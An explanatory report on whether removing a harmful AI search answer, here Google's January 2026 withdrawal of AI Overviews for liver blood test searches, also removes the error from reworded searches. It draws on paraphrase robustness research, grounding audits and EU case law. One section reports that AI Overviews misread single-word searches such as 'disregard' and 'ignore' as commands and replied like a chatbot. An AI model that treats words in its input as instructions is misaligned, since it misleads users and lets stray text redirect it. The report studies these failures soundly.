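# Whether removing a harmful AI search answer also removes the error when the question is reworded

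## How AI search answers are made, and the liver test removals of January 2026

An AI search answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a search, usually from web pages the search engine has just fetched. Google's version is the AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results page. Google launched it in 2024 and claimed a year later, in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), that it had more than a billion users.

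Some of these answers contain errors that could hurt people. When someone reports a harmful answer, the operator can stop AI answers from appearing for that particular search, which is a targeted removal. Whether this also helps people who word the same question differently depends on what the operator changed, but outsiders usually see only the results page. In January 2026, Google withdrew AI Overviews for two searches about liver blood tests, and the Guardian found two rewordings that still produced one.

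### One search, step by step

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which token (a short word or a small unit of language) most probably comes next, given the words so far. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) adopted this description from expert testimony in its remedies opinion in the antitrust case against Google. A model can write a fluent paragraph about liver enzymes without looking anything up. AI Overviews add a search engine and use a language model to summarise the results.

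When someone types "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", Google's software decides whether to show an overview, a step called activation. Reid, a Google executive, testified that an overview appears when Google thinks it is good information and improves the page. Google tells site owners in *AI features and your website* that overviews "often don't trigger". The court also found that activation depends partly on signals from the search results, so what the search brings back can affect whether an AI answer appears, and the steps are less strictly ordered than a diagram would suggest.

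In the retrieval step, Google fetches the pages from which the model will write. It uses the same index and ranking as for ordinary search results. The model also generates several related queries and runs them alongside the user's own, which Google calls query fan-out. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra queries might include "best herbicides for lawns". Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, has described an AI Overview as a normal search with a few fan-out queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* (2026). A search about liver tests could therefore pull in pages on single enzymes that the user never mentioned.

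Then a customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes the summary. Google designed the feature to show only information that top web results back up, and argues that overviews therefore generally do not invent things. Google wrote in *AI Overviews* in May 2024 that the usual causes of errors are a misread query, a misread nuance on a web page, or a shortage of good pages on the subject. The summary links to its source pages. It is well grounded if those pages support its sentences, but a well-grounded summary can still mislead.

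The overview appears above the ordinary links. Asking a follow-up question opens AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which gives AI answers to far more queries than AI Overviews do. Google says the two may use different models and techniques, and Todorovic described AI Mode as having its own, newer infrastructure. Google could therefore switch off an overview without changing AI Mode's answer to the same question.

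Rewording a question can change whether an overview appears and which pages it draws on. Google says similar questions may also get different responses in AI Mode, and gives the example of asking why an iguana is a good pet or why it isn't. Answers can vary even when the wording stays the same. UK health charities complained in Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector* that getting the same answer twice was "virtually impossible". In *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google advises users to ask several versions of a question. Someone who does this after a targeted removal may well type a version that nobody has reported.

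### What was wrong with the liver answers

A liver function test (LFT) is a group of different blood tests. UK family doctors commonly order it to diagnose and monitor liver disease. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says people often receive the results with no explanation of what the numbers mean. They then search online for an explanation.

In early 2025 the Trust noticed a problem with what Google returned for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". It described the problem in the Patient Information Forum document, which Marie Curie, Macmillan Cancer Support and the Forum compiled after a meeting of 70 health organisations. The charities finished the document in May 2025 but did not publish it until January 2026. They asked Google, among other things, to suspend AI summaries on health topics in the UK until it had dealt with their accuracy and safety.

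The Trust's first complaint about the liver search was that the summary's numbers were accurate only for adult men and did not account for differences by sex, ethnicity and age. Three of the summary's references came from the United States and one from India, and both countries use different standards from the UK. The Trust said the summary's figures could differ from what counts as normal by up to a factor of ten.

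The more dangerous fault was that the overview did not warn that some people with serious liver disease get normal results on these tests. A patient could find every figure in range and skip the follow-up appointment. Abnormal results can mislead too. According to the Trust, 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver, and they may worry unnecessarily. A table with British ranges split by age and sex would have addressed the first complaint but not the missing warning.

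Vanessa Hebditch, the Trust's director of communications and policy, also said that the overviews listed the tests in bold, which made it easy for readers to miss that the numbers might not be the right ones for their test.

Diagnosing liver disease takes more than comparing blood results with a list of ranges. *New liver disease guidelines* (2026), from Liver UK (the Trust's present name), summarises UK guidelines of November 2026. These recommend that doctors start with a FIB-4 score, which combines blood results with the patient's age, and follow it where necessary with another blood test or a scan of liver stiffness. Feeling well doesn't rule out liver disease, because many people have no symptoms until the damage is considerable. Liver UK gives the example of Michelle, who learned on her 58th birthday that she had cirrhosis and had felt no symptoms of it.

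### The removals, in order

At the start of January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of AI Overviews on health. The liver search was one of several examples. Thubron's *Google removes AI answers from some medical searches* describes another, an overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts called this the opposite of the right advice.

On Sunday 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had withdrawn AI Overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question with "function" in place of "blood". The newspaper had also tried other wordings. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* relayed that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced overviews. News reports called these slight variations. A patient reading test results would be asking the same question,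 but "lft reference range" shares only the word "range" with either of the withdrawn searches. Google told the Guardian that it was reviewing the new examples, according to the first version of The Independent's report.

Several hours later, none of the variations in a new round of checks showed an AI Overview, Storyboard18 reported. Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries* names TechCrunch as the outlet that made the checks. The results page still had an option to ask the question in AI Mode. In several cases the top result was the Guardian's article about the removals.

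On 13 January the two original searches still had no overview and showed short excerpts from ordinary search results instead, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026).

Not every outlet reported the later checks. Eastern Eye's *Google hits pause on AI health answers after accuracy concerns* presented the surviving "LFT reference range" overview as a sign that Google had removed overviews for selected queries only, whereas Mathur (2026), in *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, wrote that the reworded queries had "initially" kept their overviews. Eastern Eye also reported that AI Mode still answered the same medical questions, but neither it nor the other outlets printed those answers, so it is unknown whether they repeated the old error.

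Google did not remove other overviews on cancer and mental health that the Guardian had criticised. According to Thubron, Google said it kept them because they linked to well-known and reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice.

### Google's account and the charity's

A Google spokesperson told The Independent that the company does not comment on individual removals within Search, but that it works on "broad improvements" where overviews miss some context and takes action under its policies where appropriate. Google's clinicians had reviewed the examples and judged that "in many instances" the overviews were not wrong and that high-quality websites backed them up. In the fuller statement Mathur received, Google added that it invests significantly in the quality of overviews on topics like health and that the vast majority are accurate.

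The clinicians' finding does not fully answer the Trust's complaint. "Many instances" covers everything people had shared with Google, and the company did not say how its reviewers judged the liver answers in particular. The Trust's main objection was that even a correct range, on its own, can reassure someone who is ill. Both sides could be right about the same text, since its numbers may match a reputable page and an ill reader may still decide not to see a doctor.

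Google had described aiming for broad improvements before its January 2026 statement. In May 2024, after overviews had recommended glue on pizza and failed to recognise a satirical article about eating rocks, the company wrote that it does not simply fix queries one by one, but works on updates for broad sets of queries, including ones it has not seen yet. It repeated this aim in March 2025. In the 2024 post, Google also described two ways of dealing with inaccurate overviews: improving its algorithms, and using an established process to remove responses that break its policies. It mentioned both again in January 2026 but did not say which it had used for the liver searches. If it had made a broad improvement first, the overviews for the "lft" wordings should have disappeared along with those for the original searches, but they were still appearing on 11 January. This doesn't contradict Google's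 policy, since it could have made a quick removal while working on a broader fix.

The Trust called the removals "excellent news", but Hebditch cautioned that a potentially misleading overview might still appear "if the question is asked in a different way", and that other AI-produced health information could be inaccurate and confusing. Pamela Healy, the charity's chief executive, said nearly the same thing in a statement that the British Liver Trust (2026) published on 29 January, more than two weeks after TechCrunch's checks. The statement gives no new example of a wording that failed, so although it shows that the charity was still worried, it is weak evidence of what Google was showing by then.

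In November 2026, the charity Liver UK (2026) signed an open letter asking the British government for safety standards for AI-generated health information and for monitoring of its effects on patient safety.

### What outsiders cannot tell

Nobody outside Google knows how the company removed the overviews. It could have blocked the exact wordings, blocked a wider topic, or changed an earlier step so that the searches no longer triggered an overview. Searches using "lft" still produced overviews on 11 January, which suggests that the removal was narrow, at least at that point. A block on the whole topic of liver tests should have covered those searches, unless the system didn't recognise the abbreviation.

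It is harder to explain why the overviews for the "lft" searches disappeared some hours later. Google had just said that it was reviewing those examples, so it may have simply removed those two overviews, in which case the next unreported wording would still have brought one up. Or a wider change may already have been under way and reached the "lft" searches that day. A list of the wordings TechCrunch tried would help to decide between these explanations. Storyboard18 and Geo News, which relay TechCrunch's result, give neither the wordings nor the number of repeats, and Geo News's account reads as if TechCrunch had tested the Guardian's own queries. If so, the checks covered little beyond the searches Google already knew about.

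Google may also have done nothing to the "lft" searches. Whether an overview appears depends partly on the search results, which had just changed, with a fresh news story at the top of several of them. Google says that overviews may not appear for breaking stories, so the press coverage could have made the overview disappear, and it could have returned once the coverage faded. There is no evidence that this happened, but a single round of checks cannot rule out this explanation or ordinary variation between one search and the next.

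The press had reported that the overviews were gone, but the Trust wrote on 29 January that Google had "adjusted" its summaries on liver blood tests, and Healy spoke of improvements in them. The overviews may have returned by then with better text, or the Trust may have been describing the removals loosely. It quoted no new summary, so readers cannot check.

Since June 2026 the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, has required Google to explain publicly how it uses publishers' content in its generative AI (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). That duty concerns the sources of an answer, not which searches Google blocks. Google has not said whether it blocked two liver searches, four, or the whole subject.

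## When two searches ask the same question

A patient would treat "lft reference range" and "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" as the same question, but a program that compares words would not. Checking whether Google's removal also covered reworded searches therefore requires deciding what makes two searches the same. They could count as the same if they have the same meaning, if one answer would serve both people, or if both lead the system to produce the same harmful claim. These criteria usually agree, but not always for the searches that a worried patient is likely to try next.

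### Meaning, need and error

Two searches have the same meaning, and are paraphrases of each other, if every complete and true answer to one is also a complete and true answer to the other. The two searches for which Google withdrew AI answers in January 2026 are paraphrases because "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests" are names for the same group of tests. A person can check whether two searches are paraphrases without looking at any AI answers.

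Two searches share a need if one answer would serve both people. A page that gave British ranges by age and sex, and warned that some people with serious liver disease have normal results, would help someone who types "my liver results are all normal, can I skip my appointment" as much as someone who asks for the normal range. But the longer the answer can be, the more searches share a need by this definition, since a long enough page on liver disease serves almost everybody with a question about the liver. The definition also doesn't sort searches into separate groups, because one answer may serve searches A and B, and another may serve B and C, while no answer of readable length serves both A and C.

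The scope of an error is the set of all searches that would return the same harmful claim if nobody fixed anything. The same search can return different answers at different times, so let p(q) be the probability that search q returns the harmful claim. The scope is then every q for which p(q) is above a chosen threshold. That threshold should be low for a claim that could keep an ill person away from a doctor.

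An answer can imply a harmful claim without stating it. The British Liver Trust objected mainly that a warning was missing, because without it a reader would infer that a result inside the range means a healthy liver. The Trust also complained that the figures suited only adult men. The wrong figures affect searches whose answers include them, while the missing warning affects any search after which a reader might treat a normal result as an all-clear, even when every number is right. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether "the error" has gone until someone has written down which claim is meant.

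A fix is best judged by whether it removes the error from every search that produced it, because those are the searches that can harm readers. Suppose an operator stops the male figures from appearing for every rewording of the reported search, but they still appear when someone asks about a woman of 70. A tester who checks only searches with the same meaning will call the fix complete, even though readers for whom the figures are wrong still get them. That tester will also count rewordings that never produced the harmful claim as successes, although the fix did not change them.

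This choice is open to serious objections. After a fix, no one can use the live system to find out what it would have said without the fix. An operator can keep the old version and run searches through it, but outsiders have only the answers that someone happened to save. By contrast, anyone can examine what a search means.

The set of wordings that produce the error can also change. If only two wordings produced it in January, blocking those two would be a complete fix that day, but a new web page or a new model could bring the same error to a third wording in February. This is a reason to keep testing searches that were clean at first, and meaning and need are good guides to which ones to try. The tester should still look for the harmful claim in the answers.

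Judged on scope alone, an operator who switches off every AI answer would also get a perfect mark. Judging a fix therefore requires a second count, taken from neighbouring questions, which are close to the reported search in wording or topic but which the system answered soundly. The fix should leave those answers unchanged.

### Six searches about liver tests

The reported search might be "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Some other searches are rewordings of it, and others are wider cases, which have a different meaning but return the same harmful claim.

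"Lft reference range" is a rewording. Many people in Britain know an LFT as a lateral flow test, the home kit for Covid, but "reference range" rules that meaning out. "Lft normal result" could mean either test, depending on who is typing. Press reports on 11 January established that "lft reference range" still brought up an overview, so the error probably extended to that search, but only the text of the overview could confirm it.

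The keyword search "liver blood test normal range" is also a rewording, although the reader has to infer the question. The person searching may want an explanation or just a chart to print, but nearly any answer that worked for the full sentence would also work for the keywords. The form of a search can affect whether an overview appears, so two searches with the same meaning may still show different results.

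The search "Is an ALT of 45 normal" is a harder case. ALT is an enzyme measured in the blood as part of a liver panel. The user wants a verdict on one number, but a laboratory with an upper limit of 40 would call the result high and a laboratory with a limit of 50 would not, so a sound answer has to mention the laboratory's own range. If the system applies a range for men and answers "yes" to a woman, it repeats the first fault in a worse form, because it has now judged her result. Even a correct "yes" can lack the warning.

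"Is an ALT of 450 normal" is a neighbouring question to "is an ALT of 45 normal". The searches differ by one character, but the fix should change only the answer about 45. An ALT of 450 is far too high and needs a doctor's attention, so a warning that people can be ill despite normal results doesn't apply. "How long do liver blood tests take" is another neighbour. It shares three words with the reported search, while "lft reference range" shares only one, so counting shared words would wrongly rank the question about timing as the closer match.

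A full answer to the reported search, with a table by age and sex, would also answer a question about the normal range for a woman of 70, but an answer to her question would not contain the full table. If the system gives her its usual figures, her answer has both the wrong numbers and the missing warning. If it takes the figures from a page on older women instead, the wrong numbers disappear but the warning may still be missing, which would put her search within the scope of only one fault.

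A translation, such as the German "Welche Leberwerte sind normal?", is a rewording by the definition above, but the system may base its answer on quite different pages. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, translated 100 shopping queries into five languages and compared the websites behind the results. For OpenAI's search model, the English and translated versions had almost no sites in common, while Claude, Anthropic's model, reused many of the same sites across languages. The answer to a translated search could therefore lack an error found in the English answer, or contain a different one.

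Two people can enter the same search and be asking different questions. Laboratory standards differ between countries, so a person in Leeds and a person in Chicago can type the same words and need different figures.

Whether a follow-up rewords the reported search depends on the conversation before it. If someone asks what a liver function test is and then types "what's normal?", the follow-up is a rewording of the reported search, but after a question about blood pressure it would be a different question. On Google, a follow-up opens AI Mode, so a tester has to check separately how far the error extends there.

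### Equivalent content in EU law

European judges have had to make a similar distinction for defamatory posts. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the Greens' group in the Austrian parliament, sued Facebook over an insulting and defamatory comment about her that a user had posted with a shared news article showing her photograph. She wanted Facebook to stop publishing photographs of her alongside the same or equivalent allegations, according to *Monitoring duties of platform operators* (2019).

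A commercial court in Vienna granted an interim order in December 2016. The Higher Regional Court upheld it on appeal but limited it. According to RPC's *Obligations to remove content*, Facebook had to act against equivalent content only if Glawischnig-Piesczek had told the company about it. Targeted removal of search answers is similar, because each new version stays up until someone reports it.

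The Austrian Supreme Court then asked the EU's highest court whether European law allows orders of this kind. In October 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) ruled in case C-18/18 that it does, and summarised the judgment in the press release *EU law does not preclude a host provider such as Facebook from...* A national court may order a host to remove any post identical to one already found unlawful, whoever uploaded it. The order may also cover equivalent posts if their message is "essentially unchanged" and they contain the elements that the order specifies. The differences in wording must also be small enough that the host does not have to make "an independent assessment", so it can leave the search to automated tools.

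The last condition follows from the EU's directive on electronic commerce, which forbids imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store. Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) explains that the directive does permit monitoring "in a specific case". The Court applied this to a particular statement that a judge had already ruled illegal. If Facebook had to decide whether every loosely similar post was defamatory, it would have the general duty that the directive forbids.

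IRIS Legal Observations reported that Facebook and digital rights activists criticised equivalent content as "a vague concept" that could restrict free expression. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 objected that filters are poorly suited to defamation because a text's meaning can change with its context.

The Court's standard is close to sameness of meaning, but narrower. It excludes a new insult that does just as much damage, because the message has changed. It also excludes a post with the same message if it is worded so differently that someone would have to think about whether it matches. By this standard, "lft reference range" might pass if the order listed the abbreviation, but the search involving the woman of 70 would fail.

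The judgment concerns posts that users write and a host stores. Its reason for limiting the host's duty is weaker for an AI search answer, because a search company that checks whether its own software has repeated a medical error is not deciding what other people may say, as a host does when it judges borderline posts. Independent assessment also takes less work when the company's clinicians have already examined the claim once. A search operator therefore has little reason to treat the Court's limit as the limit of its own responsibility.

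Part of the Court's method is still useful. An automated search works better with a list of what to look for, and the Court applied its list to the published message, which in AI search is the answer. An operator could look for answers that concern liver tests, print a range and lack the warning about normal results. This would find the answers for the woman of 70 and the ALT of 45 without anyone having to decide whether their searches "equal" the reported one. ARTICLE 19's objection still applies, since the same range can be right in an answer to a man and wrong in an answer to a woman, so the operator would also need to check the search.

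### How far answers vary before any fix

A reworded search can produce a different answer even when nobody has changed the system. Chen and Chen tested this in August 2025 with the English versions of their 100 queries, which asked for rankings of consumer products in ten categories, from smartphones to outdoor gear. They sent each query in its base form and in seven altered forms to search-enabled versions of GPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and to Google's ordinary web search, for a total of 3,200 searches. Five of the altered forms each added a request for a justification of each item, the sources, direct quotes, confidence scores or an explicit order from best to worst. The other two turned the question into an instruction or cut it down to keywords.

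For each altered query, they compared the set of websites behind the result with the set for the base query. Their measure was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sites in both sets by the number of different sites in the two sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A score of 1 means identical sets and 0 means nothing in common. Two answers that cite ten sites each and have five in common score 5/15, or 0.33.

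Many of the AI engines' scores, averaged by product category, were between 0.3 and 0.7. Google's web results often scored near 0.1, but scored 0.5 to 0.7 in many categories for the instruction and keyword forms. The AI engines changed the brands they recommended less than the sites they cited. GPT often scored above 0.6 on brands while changing many of its sources. Perplexity varied more, particularly on gaming consoles. Chen and Chen concluded that rewording mostly changes the format and citations and seldom overturns the recommendations.

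For harmful answers, this suggests that a claim can remain even when the sources change. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured overlap rather than correctness, and product rankings are very different from blood tests. Five of the templates are not pure rewordings, because someone who asks for quotes wants a different answer from someone who doesn't. Chen and Chen also describe no repeat runs of the same query. If the base query scored only 0.6 against itself on a second run, a score of 0.5 for a rewording would be unremarkable. The Google results are ordinary links, not AI Overviews. The researchers also thank a firm that sells AI search optimisation for its support.

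Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested language models without web search and with most of the randomness removed. They took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six standard tests and had a language model write five rewordings of nearly all of them. They gave every version to 34 models and took the answer each model rated most probable. On average, 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the test, got at least two different answers across the six versions. Most models also scored lower on the rewordings than on the original questions.

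Consistent answers were not always correct. Among the larger models, those that gave the same answer across rewordings were usually more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the correlation was −0.51, meaning the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. Some of the weakest models gave the same wrong answer however the question was worded. In a search product, an error that consistent would appear under many wordings, so removing the answer for one reported wording would leave most of the error in place. In a less consistent system, an error appears under only some wordings, and it is harder to find out which ones.

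In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show most clearly how trying one rewording differs from trying several. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and counted how often a rewording led it to a wrong answer. A second language model wrote the rewordings, and a third checked that they kept the meaning. A wrong answer counted as a failure only if the rewording passed that check. The tested models answered without random sampling, so randomness in generating the answers should not explain the failures.

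One tested model, Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, correctly answered 247 of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When given one ordinary rewording of each of those 247 questions, it failed on 84 (34%). When given five, it failed at least once on 182 (74%). If every question had been equally likely to fail and the five attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 87% (1 − 0.66⁵). The lower result suggests that failures cluster on certain questions, while the model answers others correctly however they are worded.

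The 34% is probably too low for rewordings that keep the meaning. A small model wrote these rewordings, and across the whole test about 35% of its first attempts did not pass the check. Yu and colleagues kept the affected questions in the total and counted them as if the tested model had not failed. When they used a generator they had trained to find troublesome rewordings, the figures for Llama rose to 55% and 87%.

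Larger models did much better. Against the trained generator, OpenAI's GPT-5 failed on 6% of its TruthfulQA questions with one rewording, but on 15% with five. The Llama figures are therefore a poor estimate for a commercial search product in 2026, which would use a stronger model and also fetch web pages.

Because Yu and colleagues started from correct answers, these rewordings could only make the answers worse. The operator of a search engine starts instead from a bad answer that someone has reported, and some rewordings of that question will produce a better answer by luck, before anyone has fixed anything. In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, rewording changed answers in both directions. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, up to eight rewordings of each question in a set of simple factual questions. It answered every rewording correctly for 6% of the questions and at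 least one correctly for 38%, so for roughly a third of the questions, whether the model was right depended on the wording.

A check made only after a removal can therefore make the removal look more effective than it was. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tester tries 100 rewordings of a reported search after the operator has acted, and 46 come back without the harmful claim. If 40 of the same 100 were already clean the week before, the harmful claim has gone from 60 rewordings to 54, and even that small drop could be ordinary variation between runs.

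Results after a fix therefore have to be compared with how often the same rewordings produced the same claim before it. For the liver searches, the published record from before the removal is little more than the example in the Guardian's investigation, published at the start of January 2026. Nobody has published how often "lft reference range" produced the harmful answer before 11 January, so even a complete list of the searches that did not produce it that evening would not show how many Google had fixed.

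## What the underlying error is and where it can sit

Testing the same rewordings before and after a fix shows only how the answers to those rewordings changed. To predict the answers to other wordings, an operator has to know what produced the harmful claim.

The underlying error is the cause whose correction would remove the false claim from every answer that makes it. An investigator can find it by changing one thing, leaving everything else the same and checking the answers again. Suppose a web page gives normal liver test ranges for adult men as if they applied to everybody. If correcting that page would remove the men's ranges from every search that returns them, the page is the underlying error. If it would remove them from only half of those searches, something else produces them in the other half.

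Switching off AI answers would also stop the claim from appearing, but it wouldn't correct the error, so the claim would return as soon as someone switched them back on.

A claim can also have two causes, either of which is enough to produce it. The male figures might be on a web page and also in what the language model retained from its training. If the operator corrects only one, the other still supplies the figures, so someone who tests each correction separately will wrongly conclude that neither the page nor the model is at fault. In such a case, the underlying error is the smallest set of faults that must be corrected together to stop the claim.

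### Pages, model and missing facts

The claim may come from a mistake on a web page. An operator can test this by correcting the mistake in the model's copy of the page, then running the same search several times with the other pages unchanged. If the claim disappears, and returns when the operator restores the old page, the page caused it. Outsiders can't control what the model receives, but they can check the cited pages for the claim. Finding it there is weaker evidence, because the model might have written the same thing without the page.

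Sometimes none of the cited pages contains the claim. Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University give the example of a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview told her to keep the child awake, but no cited page contained that instruction. To check for this kind of error, a reviewer can split the answer into single statements and compare each with the pages cited for it.

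For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered trending US searches from 19 subject categories into Google each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, using a fresh browser. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview. A language model then split the overviews into claims, checked 98,020 of them against the text of the cited pages, and classified 11.0% as unsupported. Of all claims checked, 7.0% appeared in no cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% had cited pages that disagreed with each other. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's classifications and, after settling their own disagreements, accepted 98.

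The 11.0% is probably too high. Xu and colleagues did not collect posts from social media and video sites, although overviews cite them. If those posts supported every claim counted as missing or contradicted in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages, such as weather forecasts, had also changed by the time the researchers fetched them. Health claims were supported most often of any subject, at 94.8%, but the sample contained only 74 health overviews. The check tests only whether the cited pages support a claim, so an overview that repeats a page's mistake still passes.

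Xu and colleagues also concluded that source quality is largely independent of how faithfully claims reflect their sources, which would mean that better sources alone cannot solve the problem. Their main results include no direct test of this, but they report average source credibility by subject. The five subjects with the best-supported claims (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) all had sources of above-average credibility. This comparison is crude because subjects differ in many other ways, but it does not support their conclusion.

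When a claim is on none of the pages, the model may have supplied it from stored knowledge. The operator can test this by asking the same model the same question without retrieval. If the claim still appears, stored knowledge is enough to produce it. The operator can also give the model a page with an altered figure and see whether the answer contains that figure or the old one. Outsiders can ask the Gemini chatbot the question with search turned off, but the result is only a hint because Google uses a customised Gemini for overviews.

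An audit of health questions suggests that stored knowledge could matter a great deal. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, between 16 and 18 September 2026. Google returned overviews for 96.4% of them. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the overviews against criteria physicians had already written for each question, which listed what a good answer should contain and often what it should avoid.

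For 2,065 of the overviews, the criteria included a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that physicians had warned against, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these overviews, 22.2% made at least one of those claims. This rate does not apply to health overviews in general, because it excludes questions for which nobody had foreseen a particular mistake.

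A separate program compared the statements with their cited pages. After correcting for the program's errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the checkable cited statements, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Support was much lower than in the spring audit, but the questions were longer and harder, and a different program did the checking.

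An overview's grounding had almost no correlation with its accuracy (0.01). Overviews that cited nothing earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, against 39.2% for those with citations. Among short, single questions, which are closer to ordinary searches, grounding had a weak positive correlation of 0.06 with the combined score. Mistakes by the two grading programs would also make any real correlation look smaller, so a modest link could exist.

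Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations. The model may write mostly from stored knowledge, it may write first and find matching citations afterwards, or the web pages may be out of date or contradict medical consensus. They say their data cannot distinguish between these, and that someone would need to compare Gemini's advice with and without retrieval to do so. If the model writes from stored knowledge, the harmful claim would remain even if an operator corrected every cited page.

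The pages can also all be accurate but wrong for the reader. The American and Indian pages behind the liver summary, for example, may be right for their own readers and should be left as they are. The test is to replace all of them with suitable pages, in this case British ones, while keeping the model and its instructions the same. If the answer becomes sound, the error was in the choice of pages.

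The ordinary links below an overview are a poor guide to that choice. Xu and colleagues found that, on average, 29.8% of the sites an overview cited were not on the first page of results for the same search. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results, but this number may be unreliable. *Google Plays Dumb*, by Nozzle, a company that sells search data, reports that from 16 September 2026 Google often gave automated trackers results about just one word of the search. For "easy strawberry jam", the overview gave a jam recipe, but the results below it were about a television series called Easy. Agnoli and colleagues collected their results through an automated service in the same three days, so this may have affected their comparison.

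Missing context is harder to tell apart from a poor choice of pages. The search may not include the reader's age, sex, country or laboratory. A tester can add the missing fact to the search and see whether the answer changes. But the extra words also change which pages the search returns, so an operator should keep the pages fixed and add the fact only to what the model receives. If that corrects the answer, the system could ask for the fact or give a separate range for each group. Overviews earned 32.3% of the available points on HealthBench's criteria for context awareness.

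### Searches that Google took for instructions

In May 2026 many people saw an error that no web page could have caused. On Friday 22 May, users who searched for "disregard" got a chatbot's reply instead of a summary. The Verge's *Google’s AI search is so broken* describes an overview that began "Got it" and invited the user to come back with another question. *Google AI Overviews glitch misreads search queries as commands* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports the reply "Understood. Message disregarded", followed by a large blank space, and similar behaviour for "remember", "ignore" and "stop".

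Google's software passes the user's search to a language model, and developers train such models to follow instructions in a user's message. A single-verb search can look like a command. One can test for this by comparing "disregard" with "what does disregard mean" and with a word that cannot be a command, such as "disparity". If only the bare verb produces a reply, the system is probably misreading the search as a command.

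Google accepted this diagnosis. A spokesperson told Android Authority that overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that a fix would arrive soon (*Google's AI Overviews are so confused*, 2026). The company also told Tom's Guide that the fault was unrelated to the search tools it had just announced at its I/O developer conference (*Don't search 'disregard'*). At the end of June, MediaPost reported that Google's head of search had confirmed that the system mistook "ignore" for a command (*The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally*, 2026).

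It is less clear what Google fixed. By Friday afternoon, according to The Verge, "disregard" no longer brought up an overview, and news stories about the problem appeared first. A block on that word would produce this result, but so would Google's practice of sometimes withholding overviews on breaking news. A single correct result was also weak evidence of a fix. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reports that one attempt in a private browsing window returned a proper definition, but a second returned another misplaced overview.

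In June, similar replies appeared for phrases that contain no command. A Reddit user searched for "you mean a lot to me", expecting an explanation of the phrase, but the overview read "the feeling is mutual". Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, got similar results when he repeated the search. When he tried other affectionate phrases, he got some endearments and some sensible explanations, and the endearments were more common for generic phrases than for specific idioms. He wrote on 15 June that there was no fix yet.

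Mehta also sent the phrase to the Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude chatbots. All three replied with polite thanks and no affection. This suggests the fault lay partly in how Google had set up the model for search, although the versions of Gemini he tried may differ from the one behind overviews.

The June phrases were probably part of the May error from the start, though they look like that error returning in other words. *Google AI Overviews return garbled chatbot responses* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, reported on 24 May that a search for "love me" had returned the answer "I love you!". If all these replies had one cause, it was that the system treated searches as messages addressed to it. Google's phrase "action-related queries" would then cover only part of the error, since "you mean a lot to me" is not a request for action. A fix for action words could have worked as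 intended without stopping the affectionate replies.

The evidence for a single cause is suggestive at best. Google's statement did not list the words the fix would cover, and Mehta did not report whether "ignore" still failed in June. PPC Land (2026) wrote that the "ignore" bug had "briefly disrupted" overviews, so the command words may have recovered by late June while the phrases had not. On 12 October, Schwartz (2026) showed in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* an overview telling a user that "your message might have been a typo". The overview again called a search a message, but pointing out a typing error is a reasonable response to random letters, so this may just be an odd choice of words.

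### Whether an incomplete answer is an error

Everyone agreed that "Got it" was a bad answer to "disregard", but Google and the British Liver Trust disagreed about a harder case, in which the answer may be true but leaves out a warning.

Google could reasonably argue that every answer leaves something out. In the September audit, overviews earned only 21.6% of the available points for completeness. If each missing point counted as an error, almost every overview would contain one, and the word "error" would no longer help anyone decide which answers to fix. The physicians had also written their criteria for chatbot answers, which were slightly longer than overviews, and longer overviews tended to score slightly better.

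But some omissions are plainly dangerous, and "incomplete" is too mild a word for an emergency answer if it leaves out the advice to go to hospital. Overviews advised seeking care with appropriate urgency for 94.9% of 413 emergency questions, but not for the other 21 or so. Agnoli and colleagues also cite an earlier audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy, in which the vast majority of overviews lacked basic medical safeguards.

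Under the physicians' criteria, missing content also counts against accuracy. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for incorrect statements. This is partly because about 70% of HealthBench's criteria describe content that an answer should include. Even so, a reviewer who looks only for false sentences would overlook most of what the physicians wanted changed.

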